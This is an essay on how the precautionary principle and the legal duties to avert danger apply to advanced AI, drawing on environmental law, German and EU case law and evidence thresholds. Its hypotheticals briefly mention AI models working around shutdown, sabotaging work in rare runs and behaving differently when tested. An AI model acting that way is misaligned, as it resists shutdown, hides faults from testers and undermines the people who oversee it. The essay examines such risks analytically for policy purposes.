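# Precaution and Prevention for Advanced AI: When to Act Before Harm Becomes Irreversible

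## Basic ideas of precaution, prevention and irreversible harm

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying protective measures. In the 1970s, German lawmakers used an early form, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, to restrict substances suspected of damaging the environment without waiting for conclusive evidence. Governments have since included versions of it in agreements on the North Sea, the climate, biological diversity and food safety. A newer dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the most capable systems, some of whose possible harms would be irreversible.

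Regulation has usually come late. By the time scientists established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* draws on 34 histories of hazards, from leaded petrol to X-rays, and only five of them describe precautionary action. In a few others, regulators acted quickly, but only after people had fallen ill. They restricted the drug DES and vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics, soon after four to seven cases of very rare cancers appeared.

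Learning from accidents is often reasonable. Aviation became safe in good part because investigators studied each crash and airlines then changed their practices. But this method fails if the first accident is irreversible, because it depends on people surviving to learn from the accident and being able to repair what is left.

### Known dangers and uncertain ones

Prevention means acting against a danger whose cause and likelihood people understand reasonably well. A cook who washes the knife after cutting raw chicken is practising prevention, because the bacteria and their effects are well known. Precaution means acting against a plausible danger when nobody can yet say how likely it is, or perhaps whether the suspected cause produces the harm at all. A walker who leaves an unfamiliar mushroom in the ground is practising precaution, because the mushroom could be poisonous but may well be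 edible.

AI offers examples of both prevention and precaution. Chatbots sometimes produce false statements, so a hospital that has a pharmacist check every drug dose in an AI-written summary is preventing a familiar kind of error. Suppose, in contrast, that a company has trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Its tests neither show nor rule out that the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it, so the company restricts access to them as a precaution, even though the risk is unproven.

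The European Environment Agency distinguishes prevention from precaution by how much is known about a harm. By its account, both the harm from asbestos and its probability were known from 1930, so eliminating the dust counts as prevention. From 1965, scientists thought antibiotics in animal feed were likely to lead to resistant bacteria but could not put a probability on it, so the European Union's 1999 ban on antibiotics as growth promoters was precaution, though it came late. The agency also describes a state of ignorance, which differs from uncertainty because nobody has yet considered the possible harm. Before 1974, for example, nobody had asked whether the gases called CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Precaution against such surprises has to be general, such as long-term monitoring or a preference for technologies that people can adapt when something unforeseen happens.

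A danger that calls for precaution can become one that calls for prevention while governments deliberate. The time for precaution against smoking was the 1950s and 1960s, when lung cancer was a likely but disputed result. By the 1990s, the agency notes, only prevention of a known harm was possible. In European law, the treaty article on environmental policy also names the precautionary principle and the principle of preventive action separately.

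### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The principle is limited by its conditions on damage and cost, and states apply it only "according to their capabilities".

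Principle 15 also rules out only one excuse for delay, scientific uncertainty. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they give a different reason. A government could say, for example, that it has more urgent uses for the money.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, reproduced in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The threat does not have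 to be serious or irreversible, and the measures do not have to be cost-effective. The statement also places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public, so the proponent loses if the question of safety stays open.

Writers who quote the Wingspread statement often leave out its last part, on procedure. It says that the process of applying the precautionary principle must be open and democratic, include those whom the activity may affect, and examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. Turner and Hartzell complain that the statement's central sentence does not settle who must take precautionary measures or who must pay for them.

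The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials guidelines for applying the principle. The Commission, the European Union's executive, also wanted to stop anyone from using the principle as disguised protectionism. An authority may invoke it when potentially dangerous effects have been identified and scientists have evaluated the evidence as completely as they can, but the risk is still too uncertain to determine. The preliminary evaluation must give "reasonable grounds for concern". Even then, the right response may be not to act, or to fund research instead of passing a law. The Commission calls deciding how much risk a society should accept "an eminently political responsibility".

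If the authority does act, it must treat comparable cases alike, stay consistent with earlier measures and examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. The Commission adds two requirements that the Rio and Wingspread texts do not spell out:

- *Proportionality* means fitting the measure to the level of protection that the society has chosen. A total ban may be excessive, although in certain cases it is the only possible response.
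- *Review* means that the authority keeps the measure only while the science is incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society.

In its discussion of world trade rules, the Commission explains that a precautionary measure can be provisional without having an expiry date. How long it stays in force depends on how knowledge advances.

The Commission is more guarded about the burden of proof than the Wingspread group. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the communication, producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already show that their products are safe. An authority may shift the burden to producers of other products case by case, but not as a general rule.

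### Three parts, and what happens when they change

These texts differ in tone and ambition but share the same structure. Turner and Hartzell take this analysis from the philosopher Neil Manson, who argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has three parts. The *damage condition* specifies the harmful effect that an activity might have. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the causal connection between the activity and the effect. The *remedy* is what should follow when a case meets both conditions, and it can range from researching alternatives to ending the activity. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that the lawyer Arie Trouwborst found the same "tripod" when he reviewed the formulations in international law.

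The table sets out the three texts in this form and adds two more rules. One comes from the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. The European Commission considers the Charter the first international recognition of the principle. Manson constructed the other rule for the purpose of criticism and named it the "catastrophe principle".

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
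|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects on nature | Nobody fully understands the effects | The activity should not go ahead |
| Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full scientific certainty | No delay of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links still open | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
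| European Commission (2000) | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | A decision whether to act; any measure must be proportionate and subject to review |
| Manson's catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | A measure against the activity |

Much of the literature divides precautionary rules into weak and strong versions. Steel describes weak versions as holding that uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat, and strong versions as requiring precaution against any scientifically plausible and serious hazard. Rio is the standard example of a weak version and Wingspread of a strong one. The Commission's text is between the two because it authorises and regulates precautionary action but does not require it.

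The two labels are a little crude, because a drafter can strengthen or weaken each part of the rule separately. Lowering the damage condition from catastrophe to any harm, or the knowledge condition from good evidence to bare possibility, brings far more activities under the rule. Making the remedy stricter, from permission to duty or from a research programme to a ban, leaves the number of cases unchanged but increases the burden in each. Manson's catastrophe principle requires very severe damage but almost no evidence that it will occur, and critics object that rules of this sort end up forbidding everything, including the precaution itself.

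Suppose that a company plans to train a model far more capable than any existing one. Some researchers think that the result could be loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. They can describe how it might happen and have some laboratory results, but they have no agreed probability. All three texts concern health or the environment, so applying them here takes some stretching, but the differences come out clearly:

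- On the Rio wording, a government could not reject a cheap safeguard merely because the science is unsettled. It could still reject the safeguard for some other reason.
- On the Wingspread wording, somebody should take measures now, and the company would have to make the case for safety.
- On the Commission's guidelines, officials would begin with a scientific evaluation. They could then choose anything from further research to a halt, and they would have to revisit the choice as results came in.

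"Precautionary measure" is a loose term. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from the activity, making harm less likely, making it smaller, and arranging in advance to repair it. For AI, these might be a decision not to train the model, safeguards during training, limits on who may use it, and a compensation fund. A compensation fund is of no use against irreparable harm, so it is important to know which harms are irreparable.

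### Degrees of irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that environmentalists who worry about irreversibility mean a large-scale change in environmental conditions that is permanent or nearly so. This is much narrower than the sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. In that broader sense, even a person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working loses the afternoon irreversibly. Sunstein suggests that no clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible, and that the two may lie on a continuum, depending on how much it would cost to restore the earlier state and how long it would take. People can replant many forests at considerable expense, but the deaths of 200 people from air pollution are permanent.

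Permanence alone does not justify special precaution either. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but the harm is too small to call for a special principle. On this reading, irreversibility makes an already large harm worse. The Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible" therefore seems slightly careless, because it would also cover trivial permanent losses.

Economists use "irreversible" differently, for costs that an investor cannot recover. That usage led to the idea of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein also describes an ethical sense, in which people call the loss of a species irreversible because the species was unique and no sum of money is equivalent to it. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) instead distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. The most useful sense for AI is the practical one, in which a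 harm is irreversible if no later effort can undo it, or can undo it only at extraordinary cost or over a very long time.

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, because nobody would be left to undo it. Permanent loss of control over AI comes close, since people might survive but would have lost the means to correct whatever went wrong. Loss of control can also be temporary, as when an AI system ignores its operators for an hour before they cut the power. Permanent loss is mostly a concern with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because such a system might be able to stop people from regaining control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research area.

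Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, though any harm that results may not be. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Such models "cannot be contained" after release, in the words of the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, and other people can retrain them to bypass the built-in safeguards. Public weights also make misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). The amount of harm depends on what the model can do, and a weak model may never hurt anyone even though it remains permanently available.

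Entrenched dependence is a mild form of irreversibility, at least at first. Suppose a tax office hands its casework to AI systems and, over ten years, lets go the staff who knew how to do it by hand. The office could still go back, but the longer it waits, the more people it would have to retrain and the more procedures it would have to rebuild. Because no single decision makes such a change irreversible, it is hard to say when the point of no return has passed, meaning the time after which the available countermeasures can no longer much reduce the risk.

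### Who favours precaution for AI, and who opposes it

Many AI safety researchers support precaution, as do policy organisations that want developers to show that the most capable models are safe before releasing or even building them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that there was a gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The Centre for Future Generations wants tiered release, with a model's openness depending on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Others go further and want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

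Opposition comes from some investors and developers, advocates of open models, and researchers who regard the gravest scenarios as too speculative to regulate. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle as an enemy in a 2023 manifesto. The principle had opponents long before anyone applied it to AI. Gary Marchant and Kenneth Mossman, whom Steel quotes at the start of his book, thought it might be the most "reckless, arbitrary, and ill-advised" new concept in environmental policy. Others take a middle position, such as Sunstein, who criticises the general principle but finds a narrower one plausible for irreversible environmental harms.

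## The legal duty to avert danger, and how far it reaches AI

Supporters and opponents of precaution mostly argue about what governments should do about AI, which is a separate question from what the law already requires of them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. The argument relies on ideas that courts developed in much older disputes over reactors, waste dumps and animal feed. German judges have been unusually explicit about how likely a disaster must be before the state has to act.

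### Danger and precaution in German law

German police law gives authorities a general power to avert danger (*Gefahrenabwehr*). A danger, by the usual definition, is a situation that is sufficiently likely to damage a protected interest such as life, health or property if events run their expected course. Authorities can act before the damage occurs, but they normally need more than a bare possibility that it will.

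The probability that counts as sufficient depends on how great the harm would be. Marburger (1981) explains that the legal concept of danger combines the likelihood of harm with its possible extent, so even a remote possibility can exceptionally be enough. A one per cent chance that a wartime bomb will explode under a street justifies clearing it, but a one per cent chance that a loose tile will scratch a parked car does not. Courts do not calculate, but the rule works roughly like p = c/H, where p is the required probability, H the size of the harm and c a constant. If the harm is a thousand times greater, the required probability is a thousand times lower. If H is the loss of everything, almost any predicted catastrophe would meet this test, so the courts also needed a lower limit.

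Environmental and nuclear law added a second layer, *Vorsorge*, or precaution, which lets an authority demand safeguards even when a risk is below the threshold of danger. The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers emissions from industrial plants, requires operators in separate clauses to avoid harmful effects and to take precautions against them. The risk that remains after both is called residual risk, and the public has to accept it. Marburger deplores the number of terms nuclear lawyers have produced for these layers. They have even argued over whether to call residual risk *Restrisiko* or *Risikorest*.

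### Kalkar and the limit of practical reason

In December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar in the Rhineland. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought that plutonium had such grave implications that parliament itself should set more concrete criteria for fast breeders. The question went to the German Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Atomic Energy Act as it stood in its *Kalkar Case 1* decision (1978).

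The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court compared this standard with two weaker ones. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules, which are easy to establish but lag behind new technology, or to the state of the art, which does not require general recognition. Because the Act also included current science, the court concluded that the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet build it.

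The judges also accepted that a licence could not require absolute certainty, because demanding it would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any state approval of technology. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it had to be, until the damage was ruled out for practical purposes by the standards of science and technology. Uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" was inescapable, and all citizens had to bear it.

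Parliament and government decide most of what falls on either side of that threshold. But the court added that all organs of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and that parliament may have to reconsider an earlier decision when unexpected developments cast doubt on its basis.

Such a decision can change even if the estimated risk does not. After the Fukushima reactor disaster of March 2011, the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to set a closing date for every nuclear plant in the country. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten 2012) reports the reasoning of the government's ethics commission, which thought that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed but that more people now saw a large accident as real instead of hypothetical.

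### What the collider complainant failed to show

Everyone in the Kalkar case agreed that plutonium can kill, but in 2010 the same court dealt with a danger whose existence was disputed. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European research organisation CERN, would create small black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany, as a member state of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy, at least until someone had refuted the warning by experiment.

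A three-judge chamber of the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take the case, but its statement of the law favours precaution. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. An event of apocalyptic proportions must be practically impossible according to current science and technology. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or experts cannot fully exclude one, the authorities must take suitable precautions. If the state helps create the risk, it must stop doing so.

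The complainant lost because she had not shown that there was any danger for this rule to apply to. The judges required several things of her:

- She had to give a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the harm. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.
- She had to engage with the counter-arguments at an adequate technical level. Cosmic rays, for example, have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without ill effect.
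- Her supporting ideas could not contradict the accepted knowledge of the field. She relied on notions such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.
- Other people had to be able to test the causal chain independently. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project with a warning made up for the purpose.

She also could not meet these requirements by asking the government to prove her wrong. Even the few scientists who thought disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her either, because the state must act on it only once somebody has substantiated the warning. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about."

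The chamber also held that government must consider all tenable scientific findings but need not follow each of them, and that judges cannot settle a scientific controversy in the government's place. Judges can intervene if the state has done nothing or if its measures are wholly inadequate. Anyone bringing a complaint about AI would therefore have to substantiate the danger and then, which may well be harder, show that the government's response falls that far short.

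### The European Union's test

The leading EU judgment concerns the 1999 ban on antibiotics in animal feed. Pfizer Animal Health made one of the banned products, virginiamycin, and sued to annul the ban. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, and nobody had proved that resistant bacteria in farm animals would make related drugs useless in human medicine.

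In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. It ruled that institutions may not base a precautionary measure on a purely hypothetical risk (a conjecture without scientific support) or aim for zero risk. They need not wait for conclusive proof, as long as the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. As in the Commission's guidelines, a political decision on acceptable risk had to come after a scientific assessment and take into account how severe and reversible the harm would be. The institutions could depart from their own committee's opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

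*Pfizer* concerns permission to act, but later judgments come closer to imposing a duty. Druzin and colleagues cite *Artegodan*, a 2002 judgment on slimming drugs, in which the same court treated precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment. The court described the principle as "requiring" authorities to take appropriate measures. In *Pillbox 38*, a 2016 case on electronic cigarettes, the EU's highest court said that the legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about potential risks from a fairly new product.

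The EU's AI Act already obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. Druzin and colleagues say that the Act does not directly confront extinction. The Act does not use the word, but the criticism is a little unfair given these duties.

### Prevention between states

International law has its own duty of prevention, which is older than the precautionary principle. A state must use the means available to it to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that took all appropriate measures has not breached it, even if harm occurs. A private company's role in causing the harm does not excuse a careless state.

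The duty can apply even when the harm is unlikely. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, published articles on hazardous activities that define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. This definition fits the gravest AI scenarios. But the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences" that cross a border. A virus built with an AI model's help would qualify, but it is less clear whether software copying itself onto foreign servers would.

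Courts have since connected prevention with precaution. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining. As Druzin and colleagues recount, it held that due diligence applies even when the evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, confirmed in an advisory opinion on climate change that customary law binds all states to prevent significant environmental harm. It found that this duty extends to the climate and requires stringent diligence. Under the opinion, states must regulate private emitters and judge risk by probability and severity together, and scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. The opinion itself is not binding, and it concerns the environment, where the main causal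 link is very well established.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues build their case in steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but many take the possibility seriously. People might get only one attempt at keeping control.
2. The precautionary principle now reaches beyond the environment. States have written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The declarations from which it grew, at Stockholm in 1972 and Rio in 1992, were also concerned with human life and health.
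3. Extinction is plainly "serious or irreversible damage", so states may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.
4. The principle creates a duty as well as a permission. The authors rely on the mandatory wording of the Rio Declaration, the 2011 seabed opinion and the EU judgments.
5. The benefits of AI do not cancel the duty. Rio's phrase "cost-effective measures" tells states to choose the cheapest adequate protection. It does not ask whether protection is worth having. The authors also enlist Sunstein, who accepts a large safety margin for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.
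6. The right to life gives the duty a place in human rights law, which has courts and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints.

Much of the argument's practical effect comes from the sixth step, which concerns private companies. Human rights treaties bind states and not companies, so a private developer does not break them by training a dangerous model. But states have a positive obligation to protect life, including from private firms. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, expects due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats". A state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. For AI this could mean a licensing law or a treaty, but Druzin and colleagues do not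 specify the form.

### Is precaution a general principle of international law?

Much of the argument depends on the second step, and legal authorities disagree about it. In 1998 the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body, ruling on hormones in beef, said that precaution outside environmental law "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Trouwborst, who strongly supports the principle, believes that in general international law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues report all this, mostly in their footnotes, but give more weight to textbook writers who consider the principle widely accepted across many subjects.

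States have accepted precaution treaty by treaty, so agreeing to it for pesticides and modified crops does not commit them to it for software. Even the seabed chamber in 2011 described only a trend towards customary status. The climate opinion strengthens the principle within environmental law but offers little support outside it. The older duty to prevent cross-border harm seems a safer foundation for an AI obligation, since it already covers low-probability disasters and does not need a new general principle.

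The human rights cases are also weaker support than they first appear. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The European judgments concerned disasters that had already happened: an explosion at a rubbish tip, a mudslide and a flood from a reservoir. The Committee did endorse precaution in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life, but it was writing about environmental degradation and climate change.

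The authors try to bridge this gap by appealing to effectiveness, the idea that courts should read rights so that they protect people in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, lead author of the General Comment, who said that states cannot intervene "at the very last minute" and must deal with causes. This is a good reason for the Committee to extend its approach to AI, but it has not yet done so.

### Is the AI risk more than hypothetical?

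Critics think the argument fails earlier, on the facts. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the catastrophes that a California AI bill was meant to prevent as "speculative fiction". The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that there is no consensus on existential risk from AI, whereas its benefits are certain. But none of the legal tests requires consensus. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority opinion among scientists.

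A careful complainant about AI could make a much stronger case than the woman who feared the collider. Prominent researchers have published accounts of how control might fail, which other specialists can criticise and laboratories can partly test. There is also less reassuring evidence. CERN's physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays, but there is no comparable natural record for machines more capable than people.

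Still, some of the reasoning in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* has the form that the German judges rejected in the collider case. The paper concedes that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself in ever faster cycles, might stall because of diminishing returns, but says that nobody can prudently rule it out. The claim also needs a mechanism and some evidence that present systems display parts of it. Loss of control over a frontier model probably meets this standard today, but extinction requires further steps, each of which needs its own support.

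### Who could enforce the duty?

Even if the duty exists, it would be hard to enforce against the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. A state can sue another in the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986, and China has none in force. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only against countries that have joined a separate protocol, which neither has done. China has also not ratified the underlying treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

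The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, but only against its member states, and applicants face a high bar when the harm lies in the future. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the court also refused to stop the collider's launch in 2008, but left the right-to-life complaint to be decided later. The court was more generous in its 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland, where an association of older women won under the right to private and family life, but the individual applicants failed because they lacked a sufficient personal stake.

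Plaintiffs could still turn to national courts. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that an American judge found no "credible threat of harm" from the collider and added that the US government did not control it. The government would find lack of control much harder to argue in a case about AI, since many of the leading developers operate under American law.

For now, the precautionary principle is more useful to a government that wants to regulate AI than to a citizen who wants to force a government to do so. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading of the principle, under which it justifies restrictions but does not require them. On that reading, a state that limits a risky model has a defence if a company or trading partner challenges the measure. Druzin and colleagues also expect human rights language to put pressure on governments without court action,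 by damaging the reputation of those that ignore it.

### One model under two tests

Suppose a company in Munich plans to train a model that will do most of the work of designing its successors. In laboratory tests, earlier models sometimes worked around attempts to switch them off. Several published papers explain how a stronger model could permanently escape human control. Other specialists think it is unsound to extrapolate from the earlier models to a stronger one, and there is no agreed estimate of how likely such an escape is.

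If a resident asked the German courts to make the government intervene, and had some evidence and a coherent account of how the harm could happen, she would probably get past the point where the collider complaint failed. Because the feared harm is apocalyptic, the state must ensure that it can be practically ruled out scientifically. But the judges would probably defer to ministers who had commissioned a serious risk analysis, heard the dissenters and imposed some safeguards. She would have a good chance only if the government had done little or nothing.

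Now suppose the EU suspends the training run and the company sues. Under *Pfizer*, the judges ask whether a scientific assessment supports the claim that the risk exists. The laboratory tests help the EU, and the lack of proof does not count against it. The company's better argument is that the suspension is disproportionate because stricter monitoring would be enough.

With this evidence the two tests are compatible, because Germany must at least investigate and take precautions, and the EU may restrict. If there were only the published theory and no laboratory results, the tests could lead to different outcomes. The German test could still trigger a duty, because scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe that experts cannot fully exclude. *Pfizer* would be harder to satisfy. The gravity of the harm affects how much risk the EU may refuse to accept, but scientific data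 must still support the existence of the risk. A German ban would also have to comply with EU law, including the AI Act and the rules on free movement. A German court could therefore find that the government must act on a theoretical danger, while EU law prevented it from imposing a ban.

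## How much evidence is enough to require action

The German and European judges were both looking for a standard that required more than a conceivable harm, which would be grounds for forbidding everything, but less than proof, which would come too late.

The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule close to the first extreme in 2003. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it excludes an option if there is any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful new model. Allowing it might lead to a catastrophe, but so might forbidding it, since the model might have helped to stop a pandemic. Peterson's rule would reject both options and leave the government with none.

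### Four candidates between possibility and proof

One possible standard is a *plausible mechanism*. The philosopher David Resnik argues that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as its coherence with what people already know or its analogy to an earlier case. He allows that people may find a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The weakness of this test is that plausible mechanisms are easy to propose. Every step in a five-step chain can sound reasonable, but if each has only an even chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 3 per cent chance of occurring.

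A *minimum probability* would screen out such chains. American regulators, for example, have often treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible. But applying a minimum requires an estimate of the probability, and precaution is mostly for cases in which nobody can provide one. Whether a risk falls below the minimum also depends on how finely people divide it, because a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks add up to about one in a thousand.

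*Partial observation* means waiting to act until part of the causal chain leading to harm has occurred. For example, resistant bacteria in farm animals are an early step towards untreatable infections in people. This test is more demanding than requiring only a mechanism, and harder to meet by reasoning alone. It fails if the first visible step comes too late to prevent the harm.

The last candidate is *expert disagreement* that neither side can dismiss, which resembles the qualified minority opinion that the WTO accepted in the asbestos dispute. This standard spares officials from settling the science themselves, but it gives supporters of regulation a reason to exaggerate disagreement, just as requiring proof gives opponents the same reason.

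Different measures can require different amounts of evidence. The economist Alan Randall's general version of the precautionary principle requires a remedy more potent than R when the evidence that a threat is worse than T is stronger than E. He would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. Daniel Steel starts from the desired level of safety and picks the least demanding evidence requirement that does not also rule out the precaution itself.

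### Hansson on mere possibilities

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied how to respond to "mere possibilities", dangers for which the only argument is that they might happen. Almost any action might conceivably cause a disaster, so no decision-maker can respond to every mere possibility. Ignoring them all is also unsafe, because some dangers that proved real were once mere possibilities.

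In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), a paper on nanotechnology, Hansson proposes two tests for setting aside some possible harms. Under the *test of opposite effects*, a possible harm can be set aside if the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite result. For example, a new AI model might give an unknown terrorist an unknown weapon, but it might equally give an unknown defender the antidote, and possibilities this vague cancel out. Under the *test of alternative causes*, a possible harm is no reason to abstain from an action if it could follow just as easily when nobody takes that action.

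Some possibilities pass both tests. Hansson's *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996) lists features that make such a possibility worth more attention, including novelty, effects unlimited in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance. He gives the particle accelerator as an example of something that lacks novelty, because of the cosmic-ray argument that the collider complainant failed to answer.

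Permanent loss of control over AI would be novel and unlimited in time. A developer might invoke the test of opposite effects and argue that its next model will help researchers find better safeguards. There is evidence for and against that specific claim, so the two sides would at least be comparing evidence rather than mere possibilities. The test of alternative causes is harder for advocates of precaution. If a rival would train an equivalent model a few months later, one company adds little safety by abstaining. This weakens the case for one company stopping alone, but not the case for a rule that binds every developer.

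### False alarms and missed dangers

A *false alarm* (a false positive, or type I error) is a finding of danger where none exists. A *missed danger* (a false negative, or type II error) is a failure to find a danger that does exist. With a fixed amount of evidence, a tester who makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

Scientists mainly guard against false alarms. They assume there is no effect until they have strong evidence of one, because other researchers will build on whatever they publish. Missing an effect delays progress, but someone can still find it later. Regulators have more reason to worry about missing a real harm, because wrongly approving a poisonous additive kills people, while wrongly restricting a harmless one loses its makers some sales.

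The two standards can be far apart. Let C be the harm from a false alarm and L the harm from a missed danger. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of danger exceeds C/(C + L). If missing the danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent. A regulator would then be right to act on evidence too weak for a scientist to announce a discovery.

John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts people's picture of the world and eventually does more damage than it prevents. Peterson answers that only decision-makers should give it extra weight, so that scientists can still report their findings without bias. Toxicologists already work in roughly this way. They usually set a limit for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100, though no one believes that people are exactly 100 times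 as sensitive. Some AI developers similarly add safeguards by default when they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs it 300 times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To exclude a rate of one in a million at that confidence level, she would need about three million clean runs that resemble real use. Such runs are hard to arrange because some models can distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to a press release on the International AI Safety Report carried by AAP.

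### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition of that report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the problem for general readers as a balancing act with risks on both sides.

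Chemical regulators have a similar problem, but the chemical stays the same while they study it. Researchers who spend a year studying an AI model may publish their results after its developer has released two successors. The results then apply to the successors only if the behaviour carries over, which is usually in dispute. The experts describe the dilemma but do not say how much evidence should be enough.

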